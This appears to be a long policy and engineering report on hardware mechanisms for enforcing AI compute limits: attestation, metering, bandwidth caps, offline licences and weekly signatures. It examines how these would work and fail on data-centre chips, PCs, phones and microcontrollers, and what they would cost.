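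*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a fuller system. A verifier checks that developers ran their declared computing jobs as described and that the resulting models have the required properties. To find undeclared jobs, the verifier checks that declared jobs account for the computing time at each known data centre and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. Security features in the chips would supply only one of six largely independent kinds of evidence. The others are devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

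The verifier subtracts the chip-hours used by confirmed jobs from the total available. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier confirms declared jobs that used 7.1 million. Even at their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform only about 7 × 10²³ operations in the remaining 100,000 chip-hours. This is below the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit, so the verifier can rule out a whole prohibited run in those hours without knowing how they were used.

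An ordinary PC's work is harder to describe. Its operating system may switch between programs thousands of times a second, and a single web page can run code its reader has never heard of, so the owner could not list the jobs in order to declare them. What these programs do also depends on key presses, incoming messages and the exact moment each arrives. To repeat an afternoon's work, a verifier would need a recording of all of this, including passwords, photographs and private letters.

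A signed list of the programs running on a PC would not be enough to show what its owner was doing. A PC with a trusted platform module can already prove which operating system it started, and it could also report that a web browser or a Python interpreter was running. But both programs run other code, so the report could look the same whether the owner was doing homework or training a model.

Even perfect records from every PC would not be enough on their own to enforce the treaty's limits, which apply to a training run rather than to a single machine. One gaming card would need years to reach even the lower limit, so a regulator would have to link the records of hundreds of cards to discover that they were used to train the same model.

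Random inspection also becomes much harder. If a fraction *f* of all chips took part in an illegal run, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

**chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Suppose the run used 10,000 chips. If they came from a registered stock of one million accelerators, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If they came from 30 million gaming cards, the sample would have to be about 13,800. The inspector would have to ask thousands of people to explain how they had used their home computers.

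Workload attestation is technically easiest on some of the devices where it matters least, including many microcontrollers. A washing machine's controller, for example, may run one program for as long as it is in use. If it had a protected key, it could sign a fingerprint of that program, and the verifier would know almost everything about what the controller does.

### Recognising training from its pattern

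A verifier who can't examine the job might still recognise training from how the chip behaves. Large training runs draw steady power, keep the arithmetic units busy and exchange data in regular bursts. Ansari reports that classifiers using these signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the users in that data were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who are. A verifier also can't distinguish training from climate modelling or molecular simulation by power use alone.

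At 95% accuracy, most alarms from home computers would be false. Suppose that 10,000 of 30 million gaming cards are taking part in an illegal run, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time both for these cards and for the rest. It would correctly flag 9,500 cards and wrongly flag about 1.5 million, so about one in 160 flagged cards would be involved.

Ordinary devices do a lot of legitimate AI work. Phones use neural networks to improve photographs and recognise speech, and gaming cards use them to sharpen each frame of a game. These tasks rely on the same kind of arithmetic as training. A classifier would have to separate large, prohibited training from everything else, including a student's small training project. A single card may look the same whether it is part of a prohibited training run or running the student's project.

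### Counting operations

A meter counts all of a processor's work, so it does not need to recognise training. A usage licence that expired after a set amount of computation would also need a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists quantities that a meter could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy and clock cycles (the ticks that set the pace of a chip's work). On an accelerator, clock cycles are a reasonable proxy for the number of training operations, because the chip spends most of its time on similar arithmetic.

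Ansari points out that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, network traffic and power. But engineers added them to find faults, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari judges that a secure meter needs further research and development.

A phone or PC may spread its work over general-purpose cores, graphics cores, a neural processor and a video unit. All of them would need meters if the owner could move training from one to another. Someone would also have to decide how to combine the readings, because a cycle spent waiting for a web page is not equivalent to a cycle spent multiplying large matrices.

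Setting the limit is harder. Suppose a gaming card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second in heavy use, whatever the task. Someone who plays for four hours a day would use about 5 × 10²⁰ operations a year. An animator rendering films or a scientist running simulations around the clock would use six times as many.

If the yearly allowance covered the animator, 317 cards could together perform the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in a year without any card exceeding its allowance. If it covered only the player, an illegal project would need about 1,900 cards, only six times as many, and the lower limit would stop a lot of legitimate work, including the animator's after two months.

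A regulator could count only the work done by circuits that multiply matrices, which would exclude many simulations. But the count would still include the sharpening of game frames, and people could avoid being counted by training models on the card's other circuits, though more slowly.

A usage meter would be large relative to the smallest processors. Ansari describes a proposed security block for AI chips that has a built-in usage allowance and checks signatures using about 9,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. Arm's Cortex-M0, a common microcontroller core, can have as few as about 12,000 gates. Adding one block would increase that core's logic by about three-quarters, to count operations that could never add up to a significant training run.

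### Limiting the links between chips

Large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly, so limiting the speed of connections between chips could prevent these runs while leaving other uses alone. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The group could run a model and send out its answers, since text contains very little data. It could not efficiently join other groups to train a model, because training involves exchanging updates to all the model's parameters.

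One proposal that Ansari discusses would limit traffic outside the group to one gigabyte a second. For a model with 90 billion parameters, a full update at two bytes per parameter is 180 gigabytes, which would take three minutes to send. In conventional training, the chips exchange updates after every step, and a step for a model this size usually takes only seconds, so the limit would leave them idle nearly all the time.

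Newer training methods make this limit less effective. If participants exchange updates only once every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, sending the same traffic takes an average of about a third of a second per step. Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative and notes that nobody has published an analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing.

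On home computers, the proposed limit would do nothing to stop training over the internet. A typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second is 7.5 megabytes a second, less than a hundredth of the limit. To make such training harder, a regulator would have to cap connections below the speed of ordinary broadband. That would also slow video calls, backups and file sharing, because a network chip can't reliably distinguish encrypted model updates from encrypted video.

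A limit could still affect several cards in one room. Data-centre chips have dedicated links to each other, but Nvidia removed these from its gaming cards, starting with the generation it launched in 2022. Gaming cards now exchange data through PCI Express, the general connection that also carries images and other game data from the rest of the PC. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that PCI Express could be used to get round limits on dedicated links, and suggests adding delays to it as a deterrent. In a gaming PC, those delays could interrupt games, and a limit on links between PCs would hamper studios and universities that combine many machines for rendering or simulation.

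### Nvidia's attempt to restrict one kind of work

The closest thing to a field test of these ideas began in 2021, when Nvidia tried to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned money by repeating one calculation, called hashing, as fast as possible, and they were buying large numbers of cards during a shortage. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for players and sell miners a separate product.

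In February 2021, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved the speed of Ethereum mining. The driver, the software through which a PC controls the card, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's algorithm. Games still ran at full speed. Nvidia relied on a cryptographic check between the driver, the chip and its firmware to stop owners from removing the limiter.

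The original limiter lasted less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia accidentally published a developer driver that lifted the limit on some systems, so no outsider had to break the cryptographic check. Nvidia extended the limiter to more cards in May, but by August mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed, and by May 2022 nearly all of it on most models. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limiter from its drivers.

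Limiting Ethereum mining was easier for Nvidia than limiting AI training would be for a regulator. Ethereum's algorithm was public, and miners could not change it, because they would have earned no Ethereum for any other calculation. People who train models can choose among many algorithms and rewrite their code. Nvidia's limiter also treated every miner alike, whereas an AI rule would have to allow small training runs and stop large ones.

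The comparison is somewhat unfair to hardware controls, because Nvidia's limiter relied heavily on software and had no government backing. A limiter built into the circuits might have lasted longer. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to make its limiter work, and it has a similar reason to restrict AI training on gaming cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that some customers have bought large numbers of these cards for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, because they may be cheaper than data-centre chips.

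| Mechanism | Data-centre accelerator | PC or gaming card | Phone | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | Available on recent chips | Available on PCs with a security module | Available on many recent models | Needs a protected key, which many lack |
| Location verification by timing | Can work at country level with servers nearby | Often inconclusive on home networks and VPNs | Very imprecise on ordinary 5G, in simulation | Impossible without a network connection |
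| Workload attestation | Plausible for long, declared jobs | No suitable job to declare | No suitable job to declare | Feasible for fixed programs, with little benefit |
| Workload classification | 95% accurate when users cooperate | Mostly false alarms | Confused by everyday AI features | Little reason to use it |
| Operation metering | Counters exist but need protection | Can't separate training from rendering or simulation | Would mostly count everyday use | Large for the chip, with little to count |
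| Bandwidth limit | Blocks conventional training across groups; weaker against newer methods | Ineffective above broadband speed, disruptive below it | Would disrupt calls and video before it stopped training | Links are already slow |

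## How would a device that needs a licence work without a connection?

A device with offline licensing can work without a connection until its last licence runs out, and then it stops unless it has received a new one. New licences can be delivered over the internet, by email to another computer or on a memory stick.

### Petrie's design, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal design for accelerators. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the owner can't swap in a different key because the manufacturer has signed the firmware.

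1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, and checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, and gives a sensible allowance.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

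A licence that counts cycles lasts longer on a slower device. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in 6.8 days, while a small microcontroller running at 16 million cycles a second would take two years.

### Used licences, counters and clocks

The signature proves that the regulator issued the licence, but not that the licence is unused. Without the record in step 3, an owner could keep a chip running forever by reusing one licence file. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable for this record because the owner can copy the memory, use the licence, and then write the old contents back. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record's signature is still valid.

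Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's one-way fuses, which nobody can reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would cover just under two years of weekly licences, and a car used for 15 years would need about 780.

The design also discards any unused allowance when the chip loses power. This hardly matters for an accelerator that runs for months at a time, but a laptop shut down every evening would use up a licence a day. To preserve the unused allowance, the chip would need rewritable memory that outsiders cannot alter, and many cheap processors have none.

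A chip can avoid keeping records by requesting a fresh licence each time it starts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies this idea to thousands of small security blocks spread across an accelerator. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, generates a random number, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. An old licence is useless because the number will almost certainly never recur. But every restart requires an exchange with the authoriser, so a laptop built this way would not start on a plane without Wi-Fi.

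A licence with an expiry date has a different weakness, because it depends on the chip having the correct date. A device's clock stops without power unless it has its own battery, and owners can usually change the time. In August 2008, VMware accidentally left expiry code from a test version in its server software, and customers around the world could not start their virtual machines. Many got them running again by setting the clock back.

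Counting cycles removes the need for a date, but an unused allowance never expires, so a thief can store a device for years and still use it. Owners might also tamper with the counter. Petrie's 2024 design would compare several readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they differed. In a phone, the same rule could lock out an honest owner whose hardware was faulty.

### How long should a licence last?

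An outage and a refusal have the same effect on the chip, since no valid licence arrives in either case. A device that can work offline for a month can therefore also run for a month after the regulator stops licensing it. An explicit order to stop would not solve this, because the owner could block the message. Petrie argues that the chip should stop by default because nobody can reliably send a signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

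Renewing early lets a device keep working through a longer server outage without needing a longer licence. If devices with weekly licences renewed only on the last day, a one-day server failure would lock about one in seven. If they began trying halfway through the week, an outage of up to three and a half days would lock none. Microsoft's activation system for organisations uses early renewal. An activation lasts 180 days, but each PC tries to renew it every seven days.

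The table assumes that devices start renewing halfway through a licence and that a diverted device has just received a new one. The amounts of computation are based on the same speeds and 50% utilisation as the earlier training estimates.

| Licence length | Outage that every device survives | Operations by 10,000 diverted H100s | Operations by 100 gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 8.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
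| 1 week | 3.5 days | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 30 days | 15 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 180 days | 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 1 year | 6 months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²³ |

Ten thousand H100s would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 28 hours, so even a weekly licence would be too long to stop them. A hundred gaming cards would stay below that limit for a year. Ordinary devices could therefore have much longer licences than accelerators, which would spare their owners most of the trouble of renewing them. Large networks of ordinary devices would need shorter licences. On the earlier estimate, 10,000 gaming cards would reach the limit in about 70 days, so a 30-day licence could interrupt the run and a 180-day licence might not, though the regulator would still have to find out which cards to cut off.

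Spare licences have the same drawback as long ones. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but an owner who expects a ban could stockpile them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for a signed report showing that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. This limits the stockpile, but it also limits the owner's protection against an outage.

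The length of a licence also determines how often somebody has to decide whether to renew it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a licence for deployed AI agents that has both a computing budget and an expiry date. At the end of each period, the people whom the agent affects decide whether it may continue. That could work for one agent with a known group of users, but a regulator with billions of devices would have to renew nearly all of their licences automatically.

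### Buterin's weekly signatures

*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) proposes a licence that would be the same for every device. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, first published the essay in January 2025 as *d/acc: one year later*.

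Any of the bodies could stop the chips by withholding its signature. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin as saying the purpose is to be able to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" at a critical moment. He would choose this only if he were convinced that making people legally liable for harm was not enough.

Because the signatures in Buterin's scheme would not name a device, nobody could authorise or pause one chip without doing the same to all the others. Petrie's design, by contrast, can cut off a single owner. Buterin sees the all-or-nothing signature as a strength, because he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from ordinary AI rules and it makes such exemptions hard. But it also makes the scheme useless against smuggling, since a stolen chip could read the same public signatures as a legal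 one.

The essay does not specify how a chip would check that a signature is new. Numbering the signatures and having the chip accept each number only once would not be enough. If a chip had spent a year in a warehouse when the pause began, its owner could feed it the 52 signatures published during that year, one after another, and run it for another year. A clock that kept time without outside power would prevent this. So would requiring each signature to cover a fresh random number sent by the chip, but the signature would then work only on that chip, and the scheme would no longer be all-or-nothing.

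Buterin wants to leave out consumer hardware, and argues that the nuisance of getting a weekly signature would strongly discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it. The Xbox One provides some evidence for this. In June 2013, Microsoft announced that the console would have to check in online every 24 hours. Players protested, and Microsoft dropped the requirement within two weeks of announcing it. But those players could threaten to buy a PlayStation instead, whereas under a universal control every rival product would carry the same requirement.

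The nuisance is also small for the devices that matter most. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not. Most phones and PCs in regular use already connect far more than once a week to fetch messages and updates, and could collect the signatures without their owners noticing. Requiring a weekly connection would be a serious problem for a microwave oven or a toy with no radio, but there is little reason to control their processors.

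Buterin's own design makes a connection even less necessary. The three signatures it requires take up 192 bytes in a common format, which fits in two text messages. The device doesn't have to send anything, so a radio station could broadcast the signatures or a newspaper could print them as a QR code. The need for a weekly connection would therefore do little to stop the scheme from being extended to laptops and phones.

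Pressure to extend it could come from the reasoning in the same essay. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If that is right, a pause that exempts laptops becomes less effective every year. His answer is to use the time to improve defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he was still arguing for more time in November 2026, when he supported slowing the construction of data centres. He thought better algorithms would let existing data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two.

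### Ten billion renewals a week

Suppose a universal control covers 10 billion devices and each renews its licence weekly. The servers would receive about 16,500 requests a second on average. Large internet companies handle more than this, but recovering from an outage would be harder. If a day's outage left a seventh of the devices overdue, and they all tried again within ten minutes of the repair, the servers would receive about 2.4 million requests a second.

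Failed renewals are a bigger problem. If one renewal in 1,000 fails, 10 million devices lock every week. If the failures are independent, about one device in 20 locks at least once a year, and a household with 20 devices has nearly a two-in-three chance that at least one of them locks during the year. A modern car can contain around 100 processors. If each renewed separately, about one car in ten would have a locked processor each week.

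With a single broadcast signature, devices don't have to send individual requests, because any website can copy the signature and any device can pass it on. One receiver in a car could supply all of its 100 processors. The broadcast also prevents mistakes about individual devices, such as wrongly listing a laptop as stolen. It doesn't help a device that is out of range or has a dead clock battery. If those two causes account for half of the failures, 5 million devices would still lock each week.

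Besides the danger of a stolen signing key, the broadcast creates a risk that every device will stop at once. If three bodies must all sign and each misses one weekly deadline in 1,000, every device would stop about once every six years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to once in more than 6,000 years if the bodies' failures were independent, but then no single body could order a pause. The bodies could instead publish signatures several weeks ahead, which would delay any pause by the same number of weeks.

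### When activation systems fail

Companies have run similar systems for years, and several have failed without being attacked. In August 2007, Microsoft's validation servers wrongly flagged some Windows owners' copies as pirated. The fault lasted about 19 hours, and Microsoft said it affected fewer than 12,000 PCs. The system was designed to treat copies as genuine when the servers were unreachable, but the servers were still running and returned wrong results. A device that needs a usage licence could not follow the same offline rule, because its owner could then escape the control by disconnecting it.

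Other failures began in the device. On 1 March 2010, many older PlayStation 3 consoles could not run some games for about a day because their internal clocks treated 2010 as a leap year. In March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working worldwide when a certificate in their software expired. The same certificate covered the program that installed updates, so owners had to download the fix manually. That December, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network equipment left tens of millions of people, including customers of the British operator O2, without mobile data for most of a day.

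These examples are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, because successful renewals don't make the news. A weekly licence, renewed early, would have covered Microsoft's 19-hour failure, but it would not have helped the PlayStation or Oculus owners, whose devices failed because of their own clocks or certificates. A universal control would put similar code in devices whose makers may have gone out of business by the time the code fails.

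### Devices that can't go online

Sometimes a whole region loses its connection for longer than a week. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's undersea cable in January 2022, and the repair took five weeks. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. If computers had to renew a licence online every week, a government that shut down the internet for longer than a week would disable the computers too.

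A grace period would help in these cases, but it would delay a cut-off as much as extending the licence by the same length of time. Its main advantage is that the device can warn its owner while it still works. The device could also slow down in stages, which would make diversion less attractive, but a slow hospital computer may be almost as dangerous as one that has stopped.

A licence can be renewed by hand where people can reach the device. For accelerators on isolated networks, Petrie's 2024 design lets the owner send the chips' identities to the regulator by email or through a website, and then load the licences that come back. Each renewal under the 2025 design would require sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry that secrets could leak out with them. Buterin's signatures would avoid this because data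 would only have to travel to the device.

Prepaid electricity meters already do something similar in tens of millions of homes, many in poorly connected places. The customer buys a 20-digit code at a shop or by phone and types it into the meter, which can check without a connection that the code is genuine, meant for that meter and not already used.

The meters also show what can go wrong. They recognise old codes by counting minutes from the start of 1993, and the space for that number ran out on 24 November 2024. Before then, somebody had to type two special codes into every meter. In South Africa, well over a million meters had not received the codes by the deadline, and their owners could not add credit until the codes were entered. Computer licences would also be harder to type than meter codes. The meters keep their codes short by sharing a secret key with the supplier, but a 64-byte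 public-key signature takes about 155 digits, so owners would need a barcode scanner or a memory stick.

A licence can't be delivered by memory stick to an implanted pacemaker or a satellite in orbit. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks every two years, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, so a weekly licence would expire on every one of them. Exempting such devices would do little harm if their processors are weak. A rule based on computing power would exempt most pacemakers and industrial controllers, and regulators wouldn't have to determine what each device is for.

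The rule works less well for cars. By Nvidia's figures, its Thor computer for self-driving vehicles performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the speed of an H100. Exempting vehicles would leave millions of powerful processors uncontrolled, while including them could strand drivers far from a signal. Checking the licence only while the car is parked would prevent it from stopping in traffic, but a driver who parked at a remote trailhead might still be unable to get home.

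## What would the controls cost in money, speed and power?

Licensing costs money even if no user is ever left with a disabled device. Chip makers would have to pay to design, certify and add extra circuits, give each chip its own secret key at the factory, and physically protect the chip. For as long as the devices last, someone would also have to run the service that checks reports and issues licences.

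Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that a cost increase would significantly burden AI developers at 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the controls, and 20% if the controls have high-level support. The same percentages would leave very different sums to spend on controls in other devices, because their prices differ.

| Cost increase | $30,000 accelerator | $300 phone | 50-cent microcontroller |
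|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | $3 | Half a cent |
| 5% | $1,500 | $15 | 2.5 cents |
| 20% | $6,000 | $60 | 10 cents |

### Extra circuits

The best public figures on size come from OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), Ciani, Parisi and colleagues built a version of it into a larger chip design for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. It took up 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimetres, or 23% (they say "about 30%"). They consider it too large for small chips unless designers cut it down, for example by removing the unit that speeds up public-key cryptography, which would make signature checks slower.

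A standard silicon wafer has an area of about 70,000 square millimetres. If a finished wafer costs $3,000, a reasonable guess for this process, 1.7 square millimetres costs about seven cents before testing and defects. That is 14% of the price of a 50-cent microcontroller. Many microcontrollers use older processes, on which the same circuits would be larger. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so the block would add at most 0.2% to the chip's area.

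OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024), a report generated by the project's design software, gives the complete chip's size as equivalent to 4.4 million logic gates. The processor core accounts for only 6%. Most of the rest is memory, external connections, and circuits for encryption, key storage and random numbers. The 9,000-gate licence block that Ansari describes is almost 500 times smaller, but it does much less. A regulator who wanted only a simple usage allowance could therefore add far less silicon than one who also wanted secure boot, attestation and protected storage.

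Caliptra, another open root of trust, is meant for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes it, specifies two 256-kilobyte memories for Caliptra's processor, while some ten-cent microcontrollers have two kilobytes of working memory in total.

The extra circuits also use power. OpenTitan estimates 77 milliwatts for its security chip, about a nine-thousandth of the 700 watts that an H100 can draw. A coin battery holds roughly 675 milliwatt-hours, so the chip would empty one in about nine hours. A sensor that has to run for a year on that battery can average only 0.077 milliwatts. If the security chip switched on for one second a day to check a licence, it would use about 1% of the battery. Monitoring the sensor's processor continuously would require a battery about a thousand times larger.

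### Buying security as a separate part

A manufacturer can add a second chip instead of redesigning its processor. In bulk, a discrete trusted platform module costs roughly $1 to $3, and a simpler chip that stores keys and signs messages often costs less than $1. Either one is affordable in a laptop, but either one can cost more than the microcontroller it would protect.

Building the security into the microcontroller is cheaper. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, sold its RP2040 microcontroller for 70 cents in bulk, and in 2024 launched the RP2350 for 80 cents. The newer chip has secure boot, permanent storage for keys and a protected mode for sensitive code. It also has faster processors and about twice the memory, so the security probably accounts for only part of the ten-cent difference.

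Ten cents is still 20% of the price of a 50-cent chip. The RP2350 was not designed to enforce a government's rules against its owner, so someone would have to add the licence software and pay for any stronger protection.

### Certification and factory keys

A free design such as Caliptra removes only some of the development costs. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures, factory setup and certification to the companies that use it. They also have to replace generic parts of the design with versions that suit their manufacturing process, and stop their design software from deleting duplicate circuits as redundant. Caliptra includes these circuits to resist attackers who try to disturb a calculation or learn secrets from the chip's power use.

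The costs of redesign, retooling and certification depend more on the number of designs than on the number of chips. If they total $2 million for one microcontroller, a company that sells 100 million of them pays two cents per chip, while a company that sells 200,000 pays $10. Universal control could therefore drive small manufacturers out of business even if the added circuits were free.

Each chip would need its own secret key and certificate. CHIPS Alliance says companies that use Caliptra should prevent anyone in the factory from leaking the key, copying it into other chips or signing certificates for fake chips.

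Installing the key and certificate would add four cents per chip if it took two seconds on a test machine that cost two cents a second to run. Supplying 20 billion microcontrollers a year would mean issuing more than 600 certificates every second. At one kilobyte each, a year's certificates would fit in 20 terabytes, which is easy to store. Securing the factories would be harder, because many cheap chips are packaged and tested at outside plants, and each plant that handled keys would need guards, audits and protected equipment.

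### Enclosures, inspections and support

The cost of physical protection is the least certain, because nobody yet sells the kind of enclosure FlexHEG needs. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic equipment, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Similar protection for an AI chip would have to let out far more heat and fit into existing servers.

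Several accelerators can share one enclosure and its cost. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. If an enclosure for a rack of 72 accelerators cost $7,200, it would add $100 to each, or 0.3% of a $30,000 price. Phones can't share an enclosure, and sealing a whole phone would prevent its owner from replacing the battery. A seal that only shows tampering would be cheaper than an enclosure that responds by disabling the chip, and probably wouldn't need its own battery, but an inspector would have to look at it.

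The running costs include software updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that FlexHEG's second processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if it doesn't receive one. Under this rule, a car that lasted 15 years would need 60 updates. Someone would have to write, test and sign each one, perhaps long after the manufacturer had stopped selling the car.

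Factory inspection also becomes expensive at this scale. For FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one in 1,000 finished devices, with detailed physical imaging of at least some of them. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. At that rate, inspectors would test 10,000 devices a year if 10 million accelerators were made, and 20 million if 20 billion microcontrollers were made. At $100 each, the microcontroller tests would cost $2 billion a year. A lower sampling rate would probably be enough for microcontrollers, because an attacker would need to compromise an enormous number of them to gain useful computing power.

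The servers would cost little by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that locating AI chips would cost at most $12.5 million a year, and one modern processor core can sign thousands of licences a second. Helping people whose devices have stopped working would cost more. If 10 million devices locked each week, as in the earlier example, and one in ten led to a $5 support call, the calls would cost $260 million a year.

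### How much slower do protected chips run?

A usage licence needs only an occasional signature check, so it should barely slow an accelerator or a phone. A small microcontroller without special circuits for the task can take from a few tenths of a second to several seconds to check one signature. That delay may be acceptable once a week, but it is a problem if a car's brake controller has to check a signature every time the car starts.

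Workload attestation is more demanding, because the chip may have to run the whole job in a trusted execution environment. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two such environments slowed Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel server processors. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). On one processor, SGX reduced performance by about 5% to 6% and TDX by about 6% to 11%. A virtual machine without TDX already reduced performance by 2% to 5%.

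The lost time has several causes:

- The processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts and checks it on the way back.
- A virtual machine's memory addresses need an extra translation before the processor can find the data.
- When a program in SGX asks the ordinary operating system to do something, such as read a file, the processor saves the program's state and clears its fast local memory.

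With two processors, TDX's loss rose to between 12% and 24%. The link between the processors encrypts all traffic, and the software could not reliably keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it.

Language models are a favourable case because they do long stretches of arithmetic and make few requests to the operating system. Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to hundreds of percent for other applications. An ordinary PC that is constantly opening files, drawing windows and receiving messages might therefore slow down much more than these results suggest.

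GPU results vary even more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on a rented H100 with its protected mode on and off. With protection on, the smaller model, Mistral-7B, produced 15% less text per second, and the larger, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced 17.5% less. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed.) Users also waited 22% longer for the first word from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger. Wang and colleagues did not measure which steps took the extra time.

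*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in showing small performance losses, but they also report some large ones.

They found that the arithmetic itself hardly slowed down. Most of the delay came from giving the GPU its instructions. The server's main processor sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and in protected mode it sends them through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per job:

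**extra time per step = number of jobs × 12 microseconds**

In one test, the server sent about 185 jobs for each step of text generation. Encryption added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds, so the model produced a third less text in the same time. In a simplified test, bundling each step's jobs into one package cut the added time from 141% to 4%.

Protected mode can also leave the GPU idle. Normally, the GPU starts on the next word while the server copies out the last one. In protected mode, the GPU had to wait for the server to finish copying, and one model lost 34% to 39% of its speed. Better software largely removed this loss in a test with another model.

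Such software changes do not stop encryption from slowing training. The GPUs constantly exchange data, and encrypting those exchanges reduced training speed on eight B200s by 10% to 13%. With the same loss, a 100-day training run would take 11 to 15 days longer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and frontier runs use thousands of them.

| Study | Hardware and workload | Performance lost |
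|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel server processor, running Llama 2 | 5% to 11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel server processors with TDX, running Llama 2 | 12% to 24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, running a language model | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, running two language models | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software, running Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
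| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned software, running MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

Asad and Grunseid report that protection does not increase the GPU's power draw. In the worst case, power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU spent more time waiting. But the GPU produced text 39% more slowly, so by their figures each word took about 29% more energy. In a run that slowed by only 2%, the energy per word hardly changed.

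All of these measurements come from servers, so they are a poor guide to the overhead of workload attestation on a phone. They are almost no help in estimating it for a microcontroller, which usually keeps its data on the chip and may have no trusted execution environment.

### One extra dollar

Suppose a control adds one dollar to the cost of every chip or device, whatever its price. The yearly sales figures below are round numbers.

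| Device | Price | Increase | Yearly sales | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator | $30,000 | 0.003% | 10 million | $10 million |
| Phone | $300 | 0.33% | 1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Microcontroller | $0.50 | 200% | 20 billion | $20 billion |
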